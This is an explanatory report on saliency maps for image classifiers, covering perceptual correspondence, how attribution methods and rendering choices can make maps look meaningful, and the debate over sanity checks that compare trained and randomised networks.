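# Perceptual correspondence of saliency maps: why attribution images can look meaningful when the model is random

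## What is a saliency map, and what does perceptual correspondence ask of it?

A saliency map is an image that shows how much each pixel of a picture contributed to a neural network's output. Researchers make them mainly for image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". Bright or warm colours usually mark the pixels that contributed most. Developers use saliency maps to look for faults in a model. Some medical researchers hope that doctors who read scans with a model's help can use the maps to judge its predictions.

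A saliency method computes numbers, which a viewer sees as colours. Perceptual correspondence is the degree to which the signal the viewer perceives matches the importance the method computed, with no visual artefacts suggesting a signal where there is none. This match is not guaranteed. Even networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can yield maps in which a viewer easily recognises the object in the picture. Explaining how that happens requires knowing what the numbers are and how software turns them into an image.

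### From a class score to a number for each pixel

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. A final formula, the softmax, usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred to explain the raw scores, because the probability of a class also rises when the scores of other classes fall. Other researchers explain the probability. Below, S(x) is the output being explained for one class and one picture x, and xᵢ is the value of pixel i.

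The gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when pixel i becomes slightly brighter. Simonyan and colleagues justified using it by comparison with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given picture, and the gradients are the weights of that function. One pass of backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of them. The number that a method assigns to a pixel is its attribution, which can be positive or negative. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and, for colour pictures, kept the largest of each pixel's three channels.

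Gradient maps tend to look noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) followed the gradient of a single pixel across a series of pictures that a human could not tell apart and found that it fluctuated strongly. The SmoothGrad method makes n copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and averages their gradient maps. Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies made little difference.

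Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. In a linear model, it is exactly the pixel's share of the weighted sum. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a pixel with the value zero always scores zero, so a black ball on a white background stays dark in the map even if the classifier recognises it. They also note that an edge between black and white in the photograph can create an edge in the map where the gradients have none.

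Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient is calculated. Most image networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(z, 0), passing positive inputs unchanged and setting negative ones to zero. Ordinary backpropagation passes a signal back through a ReLU only where the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also requires the returning signal to be positive, and otherwise sets it to zero. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and describes the result as an imputed version of the gradient, not the true gradient. The maps are sharp but hardly depend on the class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports nearly identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" in a photograph of a cat and a dog.

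Grad-CAM, their own method, starts from the feature maps Aₖ of a late layer, each a coarse grid that records where a certain kind of pattern occurs in the picture. It averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight aₖ, then computes ReLU(Σₖ aₖAₖ). This ReLU keeps only positive influence on the class. For the VGG network, the result is a 14 × 14 grid, which must be enlarged to the size of the picture.

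### Integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-input network S(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) as an example. Raising x from 0 to 2 lifts the output from 0 to 1. The function goes flat at x = 1, however, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Their method, integrated gradients, avoids the problem by collecting gradients along a whole path:

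IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The baseline x′ is a reference image that represents the absence of information. For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image. As α runs from 0 to 1, the image x′ + α(x − x′) brightens from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient with respect to pixel i along this path, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value from baseline to input. Software approximates the integral with a sum, usually of 20 to 300 steps.

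The attributions satisfy a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = S(x) − S(x′)

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied along the path. If the baseline's score is close to zero, the attributions divide the whole score among the pixels.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes 1 to the first input and 0 to the second, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, attributes ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of these results.

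Where xᵢ = x′ᵢ, the factor at the front of the formula is zero, so the attribution is zero whatever the gradients are. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore gets zero attribution.

### A picture of two pixels

The appendix to the same paper contains a network small enough to work through by hand:

S(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

Pixel 1 raises the score once it is bright enough, and pixel 2 lowers the score. The input (3, 1) has a score of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The black baseline (0, 0) has a score of 0.

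| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 |

For integrated gradients, the path consists of the points (3α, α), where the expression inside the outer ReLU equals 2α − 1. Over the first half of the path, this expression is negative, so the score and both gradients are zero. Over the second half, the gradients are 1 and −1. Their averages over the whole path are ½ and −½, and multiplying these by the distances 3 and 1 gives 1.5 and −0.5. These add up to 1, as completeness requires. A sum of only five steps would give 1.8 and −0.6, which add up to 1.2, and this mismatch indicates that the approximation needs more steps.

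Gradient times input assigns 3 to pixel 1, although the entire score is 1 and blackening the pixel could lower it by at most 1. Guided backpropagation assigns 0 to pixel 2, although brightening that pixel lowers the score. This happens because the method discards the negative signal that reaches pixel 2 in the backward pass.

If pixel 2 is black instead, the input is (3, 0) and the score is 2. Integrated gradients assign 2 to pixel 1 and 0 to pixel 2. Yet the darkness of pixel 2 matters, because brightening it to 1 would halve the score.

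### From the numbers to the viewer's conclusion

A photograph has many thousands of attributions, so people view them as an image. The model computes a score, a method computes attributions, rendering turns the attributions into colours, and the viewer draws an inference about the network. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes how problems can arise in the model, the attribution method and the display. The viewer's inference can also be wrong.

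An accurate map can look wrong when the model relies on something no expert would use. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the 2019 paper's maps highlighted a notch in the retinal photograph that is not a sign of the disease. The researchers suspect that certain makes of camera were used for a disproportionate share of certain cases. Such a map is useful because it exposes a fault in the model or its data.

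Attribution methods can overstate a contribution, miss a negative one, or assign zero to a pixel because it equals the baseline, as the two-pixel network illustrates.

Turning attributions into an image involves choices that aren't visible in the finished map. If pixels 1 and 2 have attributions of 1.5 and −0.5, taking absolute values and dividing by the maximum makes pixel 2 one third as bright as pixel 1, as if it weakly supported the class, when it actually counts against it. Min-max scaling, which maps the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1, makes pixel 2 black instead. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, still takes absolute values and applies min-max scaling to every map before measuring anything. This is reasonable because different methods produce numbers on very different scales and the benchmark compares spatial patterns. But a person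 looking at a single map loses information, since attributions of 0.0015 and −0.0005 would give exactly the same picture as 1.5 and −0.5. *CHiQPM* (2025) contrasts this kind of per-image scaling with a display that dims a feature's map when the feature is only weakly active.

When attributions have a long tail, a few large values can also make the rest of the map too dark to see. When Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues used linear scaling to display the attributions for a photograph of a fireboat, only about the top 500 pixels were visible, and those held 7.7 percent of the total attribution. Capping the largest values makes more of the other pixels visible, but it also makes the capped pixels look alike. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a cap at the 99th percentile and warn that maps may otherwise come out almost entirely black. A display can also add the photograph's own outlines to the map,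 as in the 2017 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues, which used integrated gradients to scale the pixels of the original photograph.

Human perception of brightness is not linear, so a pixel with twice the attribution may not look twice as bright. Colour choice also matters. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) acknowledges the controversy over rainbow colours but keeps them because they are the norm for saliency maps, while *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) studies how such design choices affect viewers. Viewers also tend to conclude more than the attributions support. A bright patch on a dog's head means that those pixels affected the score, but viewers can easily conclude that the network has recognised a head, which none of these methods computes.

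### The definition in *Saliency Cards*

Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Cards*, gave perceptual correspondence a place in a wider scheme. A saliency card is a short standard document that describes how a method works and how it has fared in tests, so that users can choose between methods on better grounds than popularity. From 25 papers on methods and 33 evaluations, the researchers derived ten attributes in three groups:

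- Methodology covers determinism, hyperparameter dependence (how much the result depends on settings that the user chooses), model agnosticism (whether the method works without access to the model's internals), computational efficiency and semantic directness (how simple it is to explain what the numbers mean).
- Sensitivity covers the response of the map to changes in the input, in the target label and in the model.
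- Perceptibility covers minimality, which is the absence of unnecessary highlighted features, and perceptual correspondence.

They define a method as having perceptual correspondence if "the perceived signal in the saliency map accurately reflects the feature importance". They add that the map should contain no visual artefacts that lead users to wrongly infer a signal. "Feature importance" could mean either the attribution the method computed or the feature's actual influence in the model. This report uses the first reading, which keeps perceptual correspondence separate from faithfulness.

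Boggust and colleagues call perceptual correspondence crucial in high-risk settings, because a misleading signal could provide an unwarranted justification for a decision or lead the user in the wrong direction. They consider it less important for someone who computes statistics over thousands of maps, where arbitrary artefacts average out. But averaging does not remove an artefact that appears in every map for the same reason, such as the zero at every black pixel.

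Boggust and colleagues illustrate this zero attribution with X-rays, where black pixels can carry meaning, such as showing a bone fracture. If a software vendor leaves the baseline of integrated gradients at its usual black, the map will mark the fracture as unimportant. Boggust and colleagues classify this as hyperparameter dependence because a different baseline would avoid it, but the map would still mislead the person reading it into thinking there was nothing important there.

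### What the listed tests measure

Boggust and colleagues list five entries under perceptual correspondence: luminosity calibration, localisation utility, mean intersection over union, plausibility, and the pointing game with the related hit rate. All except luminosity calibration compare the map with features that people have marked as correct. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies on the object the class refers to. Boggust and colleagues restrict such comparisons to test settings where the model is known to rely on the marked features. In other settings, a map that correctly showed that a model relied on the background would score badly.

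*Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) introduces luminosity calibration and describes it as the most direct of the tests. The paper defines a map as perfectly calibrated if, for any two of its elements, the ratio of the saliency values equals the ratio of their effects on the class score. To measure this, Gomez and colleagues mask the image piece by piece, starting with the region of highest saliency, and record how much the score falls at each step. The Deletion Correlation is the linear correlation between these falls and the saliency values. Insertion Correlation reverses this process by gradually revealing a blurred image.

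On a dataset of bird photographs, Deletion Correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.57 across eleven explanation methods and attention models. Insertion Correlation stayed between −0.12 and 0.04, which is about what random values would give. Gomez and colleagues do not judge the methods by these figures, because nobody had designed the methods for calibration. They also concede that masked and blurred pictures differ from the network's training images, so its outputs for them may be misleading.

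The definition of perceptual correspondence refers to a pixel's luminosity, but the calculation uses the raw saliency values, before any colour scale and without any viewer. Correlation is also a looser standard than the definition. Suppose three regions have effects of 1, 2 and 3, and a map gives them 11, 12 and 13. The correlation is perfect, yet in a display proportional to those values the three regions would look almost equally bright. So the test examines the step from model to attributions. The other entries in the list examine agreement with human expectations, and none of the five measures what a person perceives. Gomez and colleagues say that user experiments should follow, and Boggust and colleagues observe that research on measuring perceptual correspondence lags far behind research on input or model sensitivity.

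### Nine interviews and one radiologist

Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine users of saliency methods by video, for 30 to 60 minutes each, to find out whether the cards help. MIT News' *New tool helps people choose the right method for evaluating AI models* gives the number as eight, but the paper's abstract, study description and participant table all give nine. The discrepancy probably dates from an earlier stage of the study, because a caption in the paper's appendix still labels the radiologist as participant 8, while the main text uses participant 9.

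Participants sorted the attributes into essential, nice to have and unimportant. They split evenly on perceptual correspondence, with three choosing each category. A fairness researcher who works with clinicians, a developer of saliency methods and the radiologist called it essential. The researcher who computes statistics over whole datasets called it unimportant, which fits the exception above. So did a developer whose methods are meant to help people inspect a few maps by eye, though the exception doesn't explain that choice as well.

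The radiologist had never used a saliency method, so the interviewers discussed only five attributes and illustrated them with chest X-rays. The radiologist rated perceptual correspondence, determinism and hyperparameter dependence as essential. A method that highlights slightly different areas on each run could skew a diagnosis that depends on a small part of the image, and a vendor might choose settings that do not suit medical data. The radiologist rated minimality as unimportant, although developers often assume that doctors want a clean map with a few sharp highlights. The radiologist was used to working with noise in medical images to reduce the uncertainty of a measurement.

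This is weak evidence about radiologists, because it is one person's opinion on examples the interviewers chose. The study also did not test whether anyone read a map correctly. It does show that users with real tasks disagree about which properties matter, and that not every expert wants a clean-looking map.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse with it

Faithfulness is the degree to which attributions describe what the model computes, regardless of how they look. In the two-pixel network, integrated gradients correctly give pixel 2 a negative value. If the map shows absolute values, that pixel appears to weakly support the class, so the picture is misleading even though the attributions are faithful. Guided backpropagation wrongly gives the same pixel zero, and a renderer that shows it as black displays that value exactly. Tests of faithfulness can miss faults in the picture. Gomez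 and colleagues altered the values of one map so that it looked more and more concentrated while the order of its pixels stayed the same. Two standard tests gave every version the same result because they use only the order.

Model sensitivity concerns whether attributions change when the model changes in a meaningful way. Suppose a method assigns every pixel its distance from the centre of the picture. The map can show those distances accurately, but it is the same for every network. In the opposite case, doubling a network's score function doubles all its gradients, so the attributions change, but per-image scaling produces the same picture as before.

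Minimality can conflict with an accurate display. If a network's score is the average brightness of the picture, every pixel has the same gradient, so the correct map is uniformly bright, which is as far from minimal as a map can be. Min-max scaling would damage this map by stretching rounding errors, the only differences between its pixels, across the whole range from black to white.

Plausibility is agreement with what a person expects to matter. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, separates it from faithfulness, says an explanation can have either without the other, and calls it dangerous to conflate them. Plausibility also differs from perceptual correspondence, as a picture of a cabbage butterfly in Sundararajan and colleagues' 2017 paper shows. Integrated gradients highlighted pixels on both the butterfly and the leaf. The leaf pixels would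 lower the map's score on a test that measures the share of attribution inside a box around the butterfly. But if the network does use the leaf, a viewer who concludes this from the map has read it correctly.

A map can therefore fail because its rendering misrepresents sound attributions, or because it accurately displays uninformative ones. Both problems arise with random models. The gradients of an untrained network may describe its function exactly and still carry no information about gazelles or fractures, because the network has learned nothing about them. Rendering then removes differences that might have shown that the network was untrained. Sundararajan and colleagues (2019) warn that maps from two very different networks can look alike when the display ignores the sign of the attributions, and that per-image scaling also removes any difference in their overall magnitude.

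## What did the tests on randomised models find, and do they show what was claimed?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the maps a saliency method produces for a trained network with those it produces for a randomised network that has learned nothing useful. If the two look the same, the map cannot show what the trained network learned. The researchers concluded that some widely used methods fail this test and that people who judge maps by eye may not notice.

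They illustrated the worry with an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture and uses no network or training data. Yet for three photographs, its output looked strikingly like the maps of some saliency methods and highlighted features that seemed relevant to the class.

### Two ways to remove what a network has learned

A network's weights hold what it learned in training. Adebayo and colleagues replaced them with random values in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they started with the output layer and randomised each earlier layer in turn until no learned weights remained. In layer-by-layer randomisation, they randomised a single layer and kept the trained weights in all the others, which isolates that layer's effect on the map.

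The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its five highest-scoring classes include the correct one for 93.9 percent of test photographs. The researchers randomised it in 17 steps. They also trained two small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. One was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture, and the other was a multilayer perceptron, which connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer. Their test accuracies on MNIST were 99.2 and 98.7 percent respectively.

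In the label-shuffling test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly permuted the labels of the training pictures and trained each small network until it got more than 95 percent of them right. The network could do this only by memorising, because nothing in a picture predicted its new label, and it did no better than chance on test pictures. They explain the test's purpose with the example of CT scans, arguing that if a map stays the same after the diagnoses are assigned at random, it never explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

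They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways, each of which gives 1 for identical maps:

- Spearman rank correlation with signs: sort the pixels of each map from lowest to highest attribution, then correlate their positions in the two orders.
- Spearman rank correlation of absolute values: drop the signs before sorting, so that a pixel that strongly supports the class ranks as high as one that strongly opposes it.
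- Structural similarity index (SSIM): move a small window, here five pixels wide, across both maps and compare the brightness, contrast and pattern inside it.
- HOG similarity: for each block of 16 × 16 pixels, record how strongly edges run in each direction (a "histogram of oriented gradients"), then correlate the records of the two maps. This measure responds mainly to outlines.

They applied the last two measures only to ImageNet photographs. To find the values expected by chance, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero. A similarity of 0.3 between two maps is therefore far above chance.

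### Results by method

Plain gradient maps changed substantially both when the weights were randomised and when the labels were shuffled. SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests and became more disconnected for the label-shuffled network. Adebayo and colleagues count the gradient and Grad-CAM as passing. However, not all the measures supported this verdict for Grad-CAM, whose SSIM scores on Inception v3 clustered with those of guided backpropagation, the method that changed least. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, so SSIM, which compares small windows, probably finds little difference between them.

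Cascading randomisation did not change the guided backpropagation maps on any of the networks or datasets. It also did not change the Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are made by multiplying a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Shuffling the labels visibly altered the guided backpropagation maps, but they still gave positive attributions to most of the digit, so a viewer who knew only the picture would have found them plausible.

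For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how similarity was measured. The researchers show a photograph of a junco, a small bird, and its map at each of the 17 randomisation steps. The bird's shape is still recognisable in the integrated gradients map after several blocks of the network have been randomised. The maps also stayed similar to the originals by rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and HOG similarity. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

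Both results can be true because randomisation mostly changes the signs. If a pixel has an attribution of 4 in the trained network and −4 in the random one, it moves from one end of the signed ranking to the other, but its absolute value stays the same. A map of absolute values therefore hides evidence that the network has changed. Label shuffling had a similar effect on MNIST, where many signs changed but the digit stayed clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

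"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" makes the broader claim that some methods are "independent both of the model and of the data generating process", and that methods which fail the tests are unfit for tasks such as debugging a model. The measurements come close to supporting this for guided backpropagation. For integrated gradients, they support a narrower claim, that someone viewing the absolute values of the attributions may not be able to tell a trained network from a random one.

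### Shared zeros and missing signs

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, replied to an earlier workshop version of the paper in *A Note About*. They examined only integrated gradients on MNIST and traced the high correlation to two choices in the analysis.

One choice was to include the black pixels, which make up nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST picture and always get zero attribution with a black baseline. When the signs are removed from the attributions, these pixels share the lowest rank in both maps, and all other pixels rank above them. This alone produces a high correlation. In a simulation with random positive numbers, Sundararajan and Taly found a rank correlation above 0.8 when half the positions were zero in both lists.

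The size of the effect can be worked out. Suppose a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other values are unrelated. For a large image, the rank correlation is then

ρ = 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This gives 0.86 for p = 0.5, in line with the simulation, and 0.98 for p = 0.8. Two maps of an MNIST digit can therefore have an almost perfect rank correlation even if they are unrelated inside the digit.

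Sundararajan and Taly then left out the black pixels and averaged over 50 digits. The correlation between the absolute values of the trained and randomised networks' attributions dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomised, but it levelled off at around 0.4. They explain the remaining correlation by the integrated gradients formula, which multiplies by each pixel's brightness when the baseline is black. The brightness is the same for both networks. To check this explanation, they multiplied the pictures by two sets of random numbers and compared the products. The average correlation was 0.424, close to the level at which the correlation between the networks had settled.

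The other choice was to take absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. The full version of *Sanity Checks*, which came out after the reply, reports the correlation both with and without signs.

These results undermine the claim that integrated gradients ignore the network, at least on MNIST. They are weaker evidence that a viewer can see the network's effect in the attribution images. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative attributions in separate colour channels. In their examples, parts of a handwritten 8 change from positive to negative as the network is randomised, and the trained network's maps highlight whole strokes while the randomised networks' maps look disjointed. But they judged only a few digits by eye, and they scaled each image separately, which hid that the sum of the attributions fell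 towards zero.

They concede that people who work with images look at the picture, not the numbers, and that a careless display can lose information in the attributions. They also say that researchers still need to learn how viewers interpret the difference between a random and a trained network's map, and that they have not shown such methods to be trustworthy. Adebayo and colleagues accept that their scaling hides completeness but contend that properties like this would not affect how people perceive the picture. Whether a better display would let viewers see the difference remains in dispute, and neither paper tested that on viewers.

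### Integrated gradients without the multiplier

Few pixels in a photograph exactly equal the baseline, so shared zeros are unlikely to explain why the junco stays visible. Multiplying by the distance from the baseline is a more likely explanation. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* by leaving out the multiplier and keeping only the average gradient along the path.

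They repeated cascading randomisation on an Inception network, with ten random draws for each layer. From the third layer onwards, the maps looked random only without the multiplier. The SSIM between the trained and randomised networks' maps was also about half as high without it. But rank correlation fell close to zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was randomised. The multiplier therefore greatly changed how the maps looked but hardly affected rank correlation, which was the measure of whether the attributions had changed.

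Label shuffling on MNIST gave similar results. The maps kept the structure of the digit with the multiplier but looked random without it. DeepLift, which compares a network's activations for the input with those for a reference input, also became sensitive to the weights when the researchers dropped its multiplier.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues got a different result with text. They trained BERT, a language model, to recognise whether a film review is positive, and randomised it in the same way. The median similarity between maps was near zero with or without the multiplier. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the attributions over that list to get one value per word. They think that positive and negative values cancel in the sum, along with any pattern from the multiplier. The same integrated gradients formula can therefore pass the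 test on text even though it fails on images.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend viewing maps with and without the multiplier to see how much structure it adds. The drawback of leaving it out permanently is that the attributions lose completeness.

### When similar maps are correct

The tests rest on the assumption that a trained network and a random one should have different maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that whether the maps should differ depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may respond to it too. The maps can then agree even if the method depends entirely on the network. ImageNet photographs pose the same problem to a lesser degree, since many show a single centred object.

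In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, a common cause that distorts a comparison. It influences both what the trained network learns and which pictures the researchers use to test it. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the effect of training over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [A(x; Mₜ) − A(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x)

Here A(x; M) is the map for picture x and network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and Pr(t | x) is the probability of task t given the picture. Adebayo and colleagues' test is the special case that includes only natural tasks.

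Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which they knew what a correct map should highlight. In one, they took half of the MNIST digits, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, this network's guided backpropagation map differed clearly from a random network's map. In another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the addition. Each reached 99 percent accuracy, and each network's maps highlighted the right object.

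They also placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only the espresso's group determine the label. After further training on these pairs, a network with about 77 percent accuracy had positive attributions only on the espresso, while a random network had them on both pictures. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed all these tests.

This is good evidence against the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the network. The best reply is that its maps of trained and random networks were nearly the same for ordinary photographs, so they don't help someone checking a photograph classifier tell the two networks apart, even if the cause is the task and not the method. The average in the formula also depends on which tasks are included, so a method can have a non-zero effect overall and none on the task at hand.

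Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a network with a method that is independent of it, but they object that this requirement, applied carefully, may be too weak to separate the many existing methods. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, draws a similar lesson from their experiments. A failed test shows that the network's built-in tendencies are enough to produce something that looks like an explanation for some combinations of method and task, but not that the method is insensitive to weights in general.

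*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a more direct counterexample. The experiment used MNIST images with noise scattered throughout, and the intensity of the noise encoded the digit's class. It compared a network with more than 99 percent test accuracy to a random network that did no better than guessing. The two networks' maps looked alike under expected gradients, a method that averages integrated gradients over many baselines, here drawn from the training images.

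The accurate network had a real reason to respond to noise all over the picture, so its map was not wrong for resembling the random network's. Rejecting expected gradients because of this comparison would have been a mistake. But according to the article, the pictures were altered specifically to produce this result, and people would normally run such tests on unaltered data. One contrived dataset shows that similar maps do not prove a method faulty, though it does little to explain away the similarity found for guided backpropagation on several datasets and architectures. It is harder to answer the article's broader point that, even for natural photographs, nobody knows what an accurate network's map should look like, and that networks that are about equally accurate can have very different maps.

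### Noise and the parts of a network that survive

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation does badly under weight randomisation, but it did better than several other methods in a blurring test. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the team blurred the 30 regions with the highest attributions, one after another. The class probability fell faster when the regions came from guided backpropagation's maps than when they came from those of the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network in proportion to each input's contribution, also did well.

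The similarity measures explain part of the results. SSIM depends on the covariance of two maps within each window, which is zero on average for independent noise. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose covariance is not negative, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM. A method that produced fresh noise each time would therefore get an excellent score while explaining nothing. In the calibration in *Sanity Checks*, noise scored within 0.001 of zero on SSIM. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient may owe some of its good result to that resemblance.

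The rest concerns what cascading randomisation leaves intact. While the lower layers still have their trained weights, some of the map ought to survive:

- If the lower layers do not respond to a lake in the background, no random layers on top can respond to it either. A faithful map leaves the lake dark both times.
- Many networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, a network of this kind, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should barely change.
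- Strong activations usually dominate even when the weights above them are random. Suppose one group of units is at least five times as active as another group of the same size. By their theorem, the weaker group then has at most about a 6 percent chance of making the larger contribution to a positive output.

A method can thus get a lower score for describing a half-randomised network correctly. Binder and colleagues agree that randomising the weights should change the explanation, but they would use the test only to check whether it does. They advise against ranking methods by how much their maps change.

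This is a strong objection to rankings but a weaker defence of guided backpropagation. The arguments about surviving layers apply to networks that are only partly random, whereas Adebayo and colleagues kept randomising until no learned weights were left. Guided backpropagation may also have done well in the blurring test because blurring removes fine detail, which the method tends to highlight. Its maps might therefore do well on photographs of objects even if they depended little on the particular network. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurred images are partly implausible inputs and that this kind of test is imperfect too.

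Adebayo and colleagues originally presented the tests as a way to rule methods out for certain tasks, not to rank them. They hoped for a step towards better evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, takes the same position, treating passing as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation because a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative.

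### Repetitions on newer networks

The broadest recent repetition, in *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), covers two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and combines information across them using a mechanism called attention. The researchers compared maps for 565 ImageNet photographs before and after randomising the networks from top to bottom. Each cell of the table gives the rank correlation of absolute values, followed by the HOG similarity.

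| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.07 | not listed |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| LRP-ε | 0.34 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.39 | 0.17 / 0.30 |
| LIME | 0.26 / 0.86 | constant map | 0.25 / 0.86 |

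The randomisation was not quite complete, because the normalisation layers kept their trained values, and so did the transformer weights that determine which patches attend to which. The figures for ViT-B/16 therefore come from a network with some learned parts.

The plain gradient still passes on all three networks, though the reservation about noise applies. Grad-CAM has a better record on convolutional networks than its 2018 SSIM scores suggested. *FedXCrop* (2026) reports similar results for a network that recognises crop diseases, tested on 40 pictures from four apple classes. The rank correlation of Grad-CAM maps fell to 0.39 when only the classifier at the top was random and to 0.18 when the whole network was.

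SmoothGrad is now a less clear case. In the same crop experiment, its correlation was 0.75 when only the classifier was random, 0.81 when the next block was random too, and between 0.20 and 0.32 once earlier blocks were also random. *FedXCrop* calls this a partial failure and attributes much of the map to low-level image structure. Binder and colleagues' argument suggests that the high values are less serious, because most of the network still had its trained weights at that point. Their argument does not explain the correlation of 0.26 that remained when every layer was random, which is close to the 0.23 for ResNet-50 in the table.

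Integrated gradients keep some of the picture's structure on every network in the table, including the transformer. The HOG similarity is higher than the rank correlation each time, which is consistent with the junco's outline staying visible. However, *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests a small vision transformer on medical images, finds that integrated gradients changed more than the other methods it compared. The cosine similarity between the trained and random networks' maps was 0.63.

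That experiment also exposes a weakness in the measure. Cosine similarity treats each map as a list of numbers and compares the directions of the two lists, so smooth maps without negative values look similar almost automatically. The network's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the pixels in its top 10 percent overlapped by only 11 percent, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. Cosine similarity also stayed close to 1 for RISE, which hides random parts of the picture and records the effect on the output, and for a version of attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers. Their pixel rankings deteriorated as well, so *qZACH-ViT* treats their good results on other tests with caution but does not reject them.

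LIME's maps can look misleadingly similar even when the attributions have changed a good deal. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar colour, hides different combinations of them, and estimates how much each patch contributes. The patch boundaries come from the photograph, so they are the same for every network. This is why the HOG similarity is 0.86 on two of the networks, although the rank correlation is only about 0.25. On the fully random ResNet-50, hiding patches no longer affected the output, and LIME's map was blank.

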